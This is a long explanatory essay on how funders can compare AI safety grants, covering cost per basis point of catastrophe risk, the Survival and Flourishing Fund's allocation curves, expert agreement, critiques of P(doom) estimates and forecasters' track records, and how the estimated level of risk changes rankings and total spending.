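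It also mentions a funding bar, but gives no price per basis point. The grant to Resolution would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 30 basis points at NunoSempere's price for eager funding, or by 1.6 at $100 million per basis point. An outsider can't tell which figure, if either, Coefficient Giving believes.

Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone publishes such figures, for example that a $10 million donation would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01% to 0.1%. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) and had once worked at GiveWell, replied in a personal capacity with several reasons why not:

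- The field changes too fast. A research approach can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell can rely on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.
- Fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates.
- Comparing AI safety with global health raises hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people matter.

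The philosophical questions are a good reason not to compare AI safety with malaria nets, but they mostly don't matter when a funder compares two AI safety projects that aim to prevent the same catastrophe. The shortage of donors may not last, since Coefficient Giving itself is preparing for a wave of new philanthropic money. The speed of change is the most serious problem, but a grantmaker's unwritten judgement goes out of date as quickly as a published number.

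Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding projects, suspected that incentives also matter, because large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses and people in a small field find it hard to criticise those they know. Michael Dickens, another participant, agreed that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour and that changing a few made-up inputs would transform the results, but he still thought people should make such estimates more often. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year, said that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates. The researcher Neel Nanda saw most promise in stating a worldview and estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve if it were right.

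### Numbers without probabilities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, asks its evaluators to estimate how much good more money would do, but doesn't ask them for probabilities of catastrophe. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which 12 evaluators worked in three groups. The round ended with recommendations for $34.33 million in grants. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing the value of the next dollar, which falls as the applicant gets more money. In an earlier round, evaluators set this curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value fell in between.

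Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators themselves to decide how much of the budget each should direct. In the earlier round, software then allocated each evaluator's share $1,000 at a time, always to the applicant that the evaluator valued most at that point.

This method doesn't require the evaluators to agree, so strong support from one group can be enough to get an organisation funded. In 2025 the Freedom Track group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the Main Track recommended $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. Some of that gap may exist because a group has less reason to fund an organisation that another group is already funding. But the fund also simulates an evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone's, and that simulation allocated nothing to the institute.

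The curves are also useful after the round. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses them to work out where more money would go. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 of an extra $5 million but $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. A donor couldn't learn that from a plain list of the best organisations. But the value the curves give to a dollar isn't in a unit that anyone could later check against events, so it's hard to find out which evaluators were right.

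### Counting minutes of video

An output that anyone can count seems to avoid this problem. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They started with videos because anyone can watch them and viewing figures were the easiest to gather. Costs were harder to find, and the two had to estimate several of them. The formula is:

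quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

Abramovitch chose the last three terms himself. The audience weight is 1 for a random member of the public and higher for influential people. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the ranker wants viewers to hear.

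Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the global average wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8. Abramovitch notes that these results are averages over past spending, but a funder would want to know what the next dollar buys.

The data were less reliable than a count of views suggests. A creator with a score of 18 replied that the study had understated the viewing time of his short videos by an order of magnitude and put their cost at $24,000 instead of $8,000. With his figures and the same weights, the score was 389. He also thought the study had credited one podcast with 17 million views when it had about a million. The creator could find mistakes like these because the data were public, whereas nobody could correct an estimate in basis points by looking up the right answer.

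The weights are harder to correct. Miles's channel cost about $1 million and produced roughly 32 million viewer-minutes, or 32 per dollar, which the study multiplied by 12 for the quality of his audience. The study gave another channel, Rational Animations, an audience weight of 4. That channel's creator thought the threefold gap was too large, because people may name Miles first only because he started first. Setting the weights properly would require knowing what the viewers went on to do about AI risk. A funder could use the ranking to choose between two similar channels, but would need to know how much a viewer-minute lowers risk to compare either channel with a research grant.

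### How far experts agree

How much funders should rely on expert judgement depends on how good that judgement is. The best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research and so first had to establish what human researchers think. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

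Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If each has the same chance of picking the better proposal and they make mistakes independently, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time. If they share some mistaken beliefs, they would agree more often without being right more often, so the true figure would be lower.

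Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Afterwards, agreement between researchers who hadn't talked to each other was 49%. It rose only in comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. It reached 68% in those, but they made up less than a fifth of the total. To build their test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that on the resulting 92 pairs, other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model scored 60%.

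The 77% therefore describes how often experts agree on easy cases, and a funder will spend much of its time on harder ones. On the other hand, the researchers saw only short proposals written by an AI model, while a grantmaker can also talk to applicants and look at their past work, which probably helps a lot. But the proposals were all for experiments on AI models, and choosing between different kinds of work, such as a laboratory and a lobbying campaign, is likely to be harder.

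The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which is easy to correct. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

### The estimate inside the judgement

People who prefer to rank projects directly by how much they reduce risk argue that expert judgement relies on the same estimates without stating them, and they can cite these results as support. A researcher who expects a technique to work and thinks the problem is important has already estimated a probability and a value. If two researchers compare only their final scores, they can't tell which of these estimates they disagree about.

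Informal judgement is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that a funder who compares options by how good they feel is still picking the option that looks best under uncertainty. The favourite will on average be worse than it feels, and without a number it's harder to say by how much. Karnofsky's adjustment also needs an estimate to adjust. *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* proposes a way to work out how far to move each estimate towards the mean, so that funders can keep using the estimates.

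That is a good argument against treating judgement as an alternative to estimation, but it doesn't show that a written estimate will be more accurate. A grantmaker may know that a team tends to finish what it starts, or that a senator's staff don't return calls, without knowing how to turn either fact into a probability. Relying only on a formula could lose that information. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method keeps most of it, because an evaluator can say that a dollar does three times as much good at one organisation as at another without knowing how much risk either removes. That ratio is enough to rank them. But an evaluator who has to explain why the ratio is three and not one-third will soon need to discuss probabilities.

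## The case against letting catastrophe probabilities guide priorities

Some people think catastrophe probabilities are the wrong thing to discuss. They argue that speakers rarely say what event P(doom) refers to, that nobody has good grounds for the figure, or that nobody can compare the long-run effects of two projects even roughly. A funder can solve the first problem by defining the event, but the lack of evidence is harder to fix, and if long-run effects really can't be compared, more careful estimates won't produce a ranking.

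### What the number leaves out

Someone who quotes a P(doom) may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200, or the chance that everyone dies soon after superintelligent AI arrives. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists these meanings, estimates that there are about ten more, and wants people to drop the term. People may also have different events in mind. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, an online discussion from 2025, one participant noted that the term can cover AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of all value in the future, which probably have quite different probabilities.

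Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe but expect different outcomes, and the difference can change what a funder should support. In an example from *Taboo P(doom)*, one person expects AI to kill humans for their atoms, while the other expects humanity to lose influence slowly, with no deaths and perhaps good lives for everyone. Work that prevents the first outcome may do nothing to prevent the second.

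Even when the event and the dates are fixed, readers can't tell from a single probability what the person giving it expects people to do about the danger. This is the first complaint about such estimates from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose two people both estimate the risk at 20%. Ann thinks a treaty has a 50% chance of happening, and that the risk is 40% without it and zero with it. Bob thinks the risk is 20% with or without a treaty. If a campaign raises the treaty's chance by one percentage point, Ann should conclude that the campaign lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, while Bob should conclude that it doesn't lower the risk at all.

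Yudkowsky also thinks that forcing a vague intuition into a number can damage the intuition, and that most people lack the training to give such numbers meaningfully. He thinks P(doom) has become a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. Another participant in the 2025 discussion had often seen him warn against numbers, but had never seen him weigh the damage against the obvious benefits, such as checking whether someone's estimates are consistent.

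The ambiguity is a good reason not to plan around anyone's P(doom), but a weaker reason not to rank projects by the risk they remove, because that ranking depends on each project's counterfactual effect rather than an overall figure. An estimate that specifies the event, the years and the expected response avoids most of the ambiguity. One participant thinks it's perfectly reasonable to ask about the chance of AI takeover but finds conditional numbers the most useful, such as the risk if the leading AI company is responsible and has a three-year lead. But a funder who works this way needs many probabilities instead of one, and has to justify each one.

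### Numbers without foundations

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no grounds for their probabilities of AI catastrophe that should convince a sceptic. A forecaster could point to similar past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, but they think all of these fail here.

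Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

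Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without a past catastrophe to count, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics also gives them an idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. A reader of the essay added that AI risk also lacks a clear baseline. Astronomers can calculate asteroid risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect asteroids. But AI risk wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want that. It's therefore hard to say what a world without safety work would look like, and anyone estimating the counterfactual effect of a safety project has to imagine that world.

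Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

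Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can show who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this changes only one forecast in a hundred, and lowers the score on that forecast very little. They calculate that being 95% sure the better forecaster scores higher would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

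That calculation gives the two forecasters different questions, however, so nearly all of the difference between their scores is luck. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule. About 1,000 are enough if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. So forecasters could find out whether they exaggerate small risks in general. But a thousand questions about unlikely coups and floods wouldn't show whether they exaggerate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The main obstacle to testing that is the lack of a reference class.

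Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about governments, so a foundation can't simply adopt their essay's conclusion. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation spending its own money doesn't owe anyone such a justification, but it will still make poor grants if it relies on bad numbers.

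They also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make such forecasts. They leave out reasons the figures might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictive laws bear the burden of proof. But they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that this prediction is uncertain too, and also needs to be justified.

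### How forecasters have done on AI

Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman thinks probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful for policy because they complement scenario planning and make people accountable, since anyone can check who repeatedly predicts AI progress correctly.

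Results are now available for some of those checks. The table shows median forecasts, except in the first row, which shows the probability forecasters assigned to the actual outcome.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
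| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The task-length forecasts come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before that survey closed, a new model had nearly reached the level that experts expected by the end of the year.

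The other three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It covers 421 forecasters, most of them fairly new to AI, who predicted benchmark results well and real-world effects less well. For example, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which the forecasters had given a 30% chance of happening.

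Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who insisted on using these estimates to prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts. That advice has held up poorly, at least for forecasts of AI progress. In an earlier experiment on benchmark scores, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating the scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) found a similar pattern over the latest 18 months, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress the most.

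The experts can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about extinction, which also depends on whether people keep control of AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on existential risk. Hickman's accountability works for benchmarks, but so far it hasn't shown whose P(doom) to trust.

A funder also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. These are harder to make. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier they did much worse on conditional ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments pass strict AI laws mainly after a frightening accident. Catastrophe might then be more likely in worlds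 with such laws than in worlds without them, even though the laws help. To rank a campaign for such a law, a funder has to know how the law itself would change the probability of catastrophe.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute plan to test this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody can replay the real world this way, and political estimates may be especially weak. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that people with excellent records of forecasting AI capabilities have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will go.

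### When neither project ranks above the other

A deeper objection is that even forecasters with perfect records on everything anyone can check may not know how to weigh an action's distant effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects. Helping a stranger across the road could change which children are born and so lead to a war centuries later, but it could just as easily prevent one. With no reason to think either more likely, it seems fine to ignore both possibilities. Greaves thinks the harder cases are those with real reasons on each side and no obvious way to weigh them. AI safety may be one of these cases, because a method for keeping AI under control could also help a dictator control it.

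Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, adds that people haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely. There's no reason to expect the missing outcomes to cancel out. DiGiovanni concludes that a single best guess about an action's total effect would be arbitrary, and that imprecise beliefs would be more honest.

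An imprecise belief is a set of probabilities that all seem reasonable, with nothing to favour one over another. One project ranks above another only if it does better on every member of the set. Suppose a funder is considering three projects that cost $1 million each, and finds two sets of assumptions equally reasonable:

| Project | Basis points removed, if hopeful about research | Basis points removed, if sceptical about research |
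|---|---|---|
| Research grant | 2 | 0.2 |
| Political campaign | 0.5 | 1 |
| Larger team, same research | 4 | 0.4 |

The grant scores 0.2 on the sceptical assumptions and 2 on the hopeful ones, while the campaign scores 0.5 and 1. Each scores higher on one set of assumptions, so neither ranks above the other. They aren't tied either, because a 10% improvement to the campaign would break a tie, but it would raise the campaign's scores only to 0.55 and 1.1, and the grant would still score higher on the hopeful assumptions.

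Projects can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. The larger team's range, 0.4 to 4, overlaps the grant's almost entirely, yet the team removes twice as much risk as the grant under both sets of assumptions. Imprecision makes ranking hardest when the projects depend on different unknowns, as research and politics do.

The usual reply is that the funder still has to spend the money on something. If it picks the grant to maximise expected value, it is acting as though the hopeful assumptions deserve a weight of more than about 35%, the point at which the grant and the campaign have equal expected value. It might as well state the weight it is using so that others can dispute it. DiGiovanni's side can answer that having to choose doesn't give the funder any more evidence. People can pick one of two incomparable options without believing it is better, just as they can pick a career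 without believing that every other career would have been worse.

The reply shows that a funder can always produce a ranking, but nobody else has a reason to follow one that depends on an arbitrary weight. Imprecise estimates still rule out some options. A common rule permits an option unless a single rival beats it on every set of assumptions, and here that rule forbids funding the small grant when the larger team is available.

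How much this objection matters depends on what the funder cares about. A ranking can leave out the value of avoiding a catastrophe only if that value is positive. A funder who counts all the consequences over millions of years may be unable to tell whether it is, because they can't rule out a future with more suffering than happiness. A funder who mainly wants the people now alive to survive the next few decades doesn't have this problem, and can respond to cluelessness by putting wide ranges on their estimates rather than giving up on ranking.

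### What the critics would do instead

Instead of estimating P(doom), Yudkowsky would ask what is the least that would have to happen to prevent extinction. A funder could then look for the missing parts and pay for them. One advantage over ranking grants separately is that this can identify projects that reduce risk only in combination. Suppose a treaty needs both a way to inspect data centres and a government willing to sign, and neither exists. Funding only one would remove no risk, so a funder who judged each grant by itself would reject both, even if together they would remove 50 basis points of risk.

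Choosing a plan still requires probabilities. In the 2025 discussion, one participant asked whether a policy must lower the risk of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero to count as “preventing” it. Another favoured a permanent worldwide halt enforced by the United States and China, but thought there might be no sufficient policy if a training run costing under $50 million could produce human-level AI. Whether to fund work towards that halt therefore depends partly on how likely it is that human-level AI can be built that cheaply, and partly on whether anyone will supply the other parts of the plan.

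Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security might qualify. Governments can screen policies this way without a probability of catastrophe, but the test favours modest measures. Suppose a modest measure does one unit of good in any case, while a drastic one does 20 units of good if the risk is high and one unit of harm if it is negligible. The drastic measure has the higher expected value once the chance that the risk is high passes about 10%. A government that always chooses the modest measure either assumes the chance is lower or cares more about avoiding harm than about doing good.

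Others would set a minimum level of protection. One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested keeping the existential risk from AI no higher than the background risk from nuclear war, but that standard requires estimating two disputed probabilities instead of one. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* treats a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to seek a pause. Applying that rule only requires judging whether the risk is above or below 5%, but the middle half of AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from below 5% to above it.

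A government could require every developer to secure its models and test them for dangerous abilities, and inspectors could enforce the rule, without anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe. But legislators would still have to decide how much testing is worth its cost, and a donor with $1 million would still have to choose between campaigning for the rule and paying researchers to design better tests.

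## Whether the estimated level of risk changes the ranking

Estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 60. In 2022, superforecasters put it at 0.38% and another group of skilled forecasters put it at 25%. A funder can often rank AI safety projects without deciding which estimate to believe, because a higher level of risk raises every project's score by the same factor. The level matters when projects guard against different dangers, or when someone has to decide how much to spend in total.

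### The estimates and the questions behind them

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and of a milder catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists both sets of estimates. Superforecasters thought AI had a 2.13% chance of causing the milder catastrophe by 2100, and domain experts thought 12%. Each group's estimate is at least four times its estimate for extinction caused by AI.

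A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without setting a deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, and their mean estimate of 16.2% was more than three times the median. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) instead considered a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first.

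The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed the newest large panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts without assuming either speed of progress as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

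Some people close to the leading AI companies give much higher figures. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of AI takeover within three years was high. He meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at “something like a coin flip” if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%,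 and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

| Who | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
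| 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
| Christiano, if development is as fast as possible | 2026 | AI takes over | Three years | About 50% |

The group figures in the table are medians, except Samotsvety's, which combines its members' forecasts. Different outcomes and self-selected respondents explain some of the spread, but superforecasters and domain experts answered the same question in 2022 and their estimates differed by a factor of eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-run questions, so their records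 don't show which group's estimate is better.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their answers of around 10% are weak evidence, because the models probably learned from text that contains many of the human estimates.

### When the level cancels

Suppose one grant costs $1 million and removes 0.1% of the risk from AI, while another costs $2 million and removes 0.15% of it. If the risk is 10%, the first grant removes one basis point for $1 million, and the second removes 1.5 basis points at about $1.3 million each. If the risk is 20%, the costs per basis point halve to $500,000 and about $670,000, and the first grant is still the better buy. In general, a project that removes a fraction *f* of a risk *p* at cost *c* lowers the probability of catastrophe by *fp*/*c* per dollar,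 so *p* cancels when we compare two projects that act on the same risk.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues for a similar conclusion at any risk between 1% and 99%. Its author thinks any risk above 1% makes AI the largest existential risk, and asks whether a funder should support any project at a 90% risk but not at 10%. The author also says that cutting the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second cut would do that, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first would raise it from 90% to 99%, making the future a tenth more valuable. Both cuts lower the risk by nine percentage points, but the first removes nine-tenths of the risk and the second only an eleventh.

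A funder has to know whether each estimate gives a project's effect as a share of the total risk or in basis points. Suppose it estimates the effect of research as a share and the effect of a political campaign in basis points, then doubles its estimate of the total risk. Research will now look twice as good compared with the campaign, though the funder has learned nothing new about either. It should ask whether the campaign's effect would double too.

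The share of the risk that a project removes may change with the estimated level of risk, because people usually have reasons for thinking the risk is high. Someone who puts the risk at 90% may believe that current research methods can't control a superintelligent system, and so expect more research to remove very little of the risk. Someone at 5% may expect those methods to work with some improvement. These two people could easily rank a research grant and a campaign to halt AI development in opposite orders because they disagree about what research can do.

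### When the level changes the order

A halt also has harms that don't appear in a funder's budget, such as delaying medical advances. Those harms could outweigh a small reduction in risk but not a large one, so the case for a halt may depend on whether the estimated risk is 90% or 10%.

A reader who works on setting priorities replied to the author that good estimates of the risk would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing it, partly because the level of risk can decide whether an action helps or harms. Suppose that helping a careful company race ahead would lower the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, but raise the risk of AI takeover by a tenth of its current level. If the risk of takeover is 5%, racing adds half a point to it and lowers the total risk. At 20%, racing adds two points and raises the total. The two effects are equal at 10%, which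 is well inside the range of published estimates. The author replied that in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would be enough to make everyone very cautious, but that this doesn't help a company that faces danger whichever way it chooses.

The order can also change when two projects reduce the risk of different catastrophes. Suppose two grants cost the same, and one removes 0.2% of the risk of AI takeover while the other removes 0.3% of the risk of AI-enabled dictatorship. Assuming the two outcomes are equally bad, the grant against dictatorship ranks higher if each risk is 5%. If the risk of dictatorship stays at 5% but the risk of takeover is above 7.5%, the grant against takeover ranks higher.

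The timing of the risk can affect the ranking as much as its total level. Suppose an emergency project removes 0.1% of the risk over the next three years, and a training programme with the same cost removes 0.2% of the risk after that. If humanity gets through the first three years, it faces a further 20% risk. When the risk in those three years is 3%, the emergency project lowers the total risk by about 0.2 basis points and the training programme lowers it by 3.9. When it is 50%, as Christiano forecasts, the emergency project lowers the total by four basis points and the training programme by two. Anyone who takes his forecast seriously should therefore favour work that reduces risk soon, even if it removes a smaller share of the risk it acts on.

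### Other dangers, now and later

The level matters a great deal when a funder compares AI with other threats. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% versus 0.074%). But for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, they put nuclear war at 4% and AI at 2.13%. If it cost the same to remove 1% of either risk, a funder who trusted these forecasts would put AI first to prevent extinction and nuclear war first to prevent mass death. A funder who used the domain experts' 12% estimate for an AI catastrophe would put AI first for both goals.

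*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts the superforecasters' risk estimates into dollars, valuing an American life at $7 million and discounting by 3% a year. Removing 1% of the extinction risk by 2100 would be worth $10.5 billion to the US government for AI and $2 billion for nuclear war. For the milder catastrophe, the same reduction would be worth $5.9 billion for AI and $11 billion for nuclear war.

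Other dangers also affect what a basis point of AI risk is worth. Imagine a project that removes a 1% risk from AI. If there is no other danger, the chance of survival rises from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. But if other, independent dangers have a 99% chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival rises only from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of one basis point. A funder willing to pay $100 million per basis point would pay up to $10 billion for the project in the first case and only up to $100 million in the second.

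Other dangers reduce the value of two projects against the same AI risk by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Measuring the proportional rise in the chance of survival, which is about 1% in both cases, can make the funding bar less sensitive to those dangers. It still makes sense to work on the largest danger if the costs are equal. If humanity faces one risk of 50% and another of 1%, reducing the larger by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.99 percentage points, while eliminating the smaller raises it by only 0.5.

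The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same reasoning to future centuries. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and a project lowers it by *d* in this century alone. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, so the project adds *d*/*r* centuries on average. Lowering the risk by one basis point adds about a year if the risk is 1% a century, but 18 days if it is 20%.

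If AI is the only danger, the formula gives a project that removes a fixed share of the risk the same value however large the risk is. For example, if a project removes a tenth of this century's risk, *d* is *r*/10, and the project adds a tenth of a century whatever *r* is. On these assumptions, a high P(doom) gives a funder no extra reason to prefer AI safety to malaria nets.

Thorstad tested the argument on a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biological threats by a relative 1%. On the most favourable model, the programme cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life. When he assumed a total risk of 20% a century and counted only the reduction in this century, it cost $250 to $1,000 per year of life, which is worse than his global health benchmark of $50 to $200. With a total risk of 1% a century, it cost $13 to $50, which beats the benchmark.

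Thorstad's critics reply that the danger may be high now but fall to almost nothing later. If the risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then disappears, removing a basis point now lowers the total risk by 0.81 basis points, so little of the value is lost. They suggest that people may spread to many star systems, which no single disaster could destroy, or that advanced AI will either cause extinction or sharply reduce the other dangers. Thorstad accepts that his corrections are smaller if the dangerous period is short, but he doubts that it will be. Even one of his critics sees some tension between thinking the present very dangerous and expecting near-perfect safety afterwards. But a funder needn't be confident that the risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that it falls permanently to zero, the value of preventing extinction is still about a tenth of what it would be if the fall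 were certain, and a long future could easily make up for that.

For AI safety projects, the dispute matters most when a funder compares temporary protection with lasting protection. Suppose a safety technique lowers the risk by one percentage point this century before new systems make it useless, while an institution lowers it by one point in every century. If the danger stays at 20% a century, the technique adds 0.05 centuries to humanity's expected survival and the institution adds 0.26, about five times as much. The two are equally good if the danger ends with this century.

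### How much to spend altogether

A government setting its total budget can't cancel the level of risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models the choice between consuming income now and spending some of it to make survival more likely. If *s* is the best share of income to spend, then:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of the future

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of the future is the value of people's remaining lives divided by a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a ratio of about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product of the three is 1.8%, and the best share to spend is just under that. In slides from July 2025, Jones used a risk of 0.1% and an effectiveness of 0.1 and got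 the same 1.8%. A government therefore can't work out how much to spend from the risk alone.

The full model allows for diminishing returns. In its main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%, so the budget grows more slowly than the risk. If people care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. More effective spending can reduce the budget. If a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget falls to 12.5%, because less money is enough.

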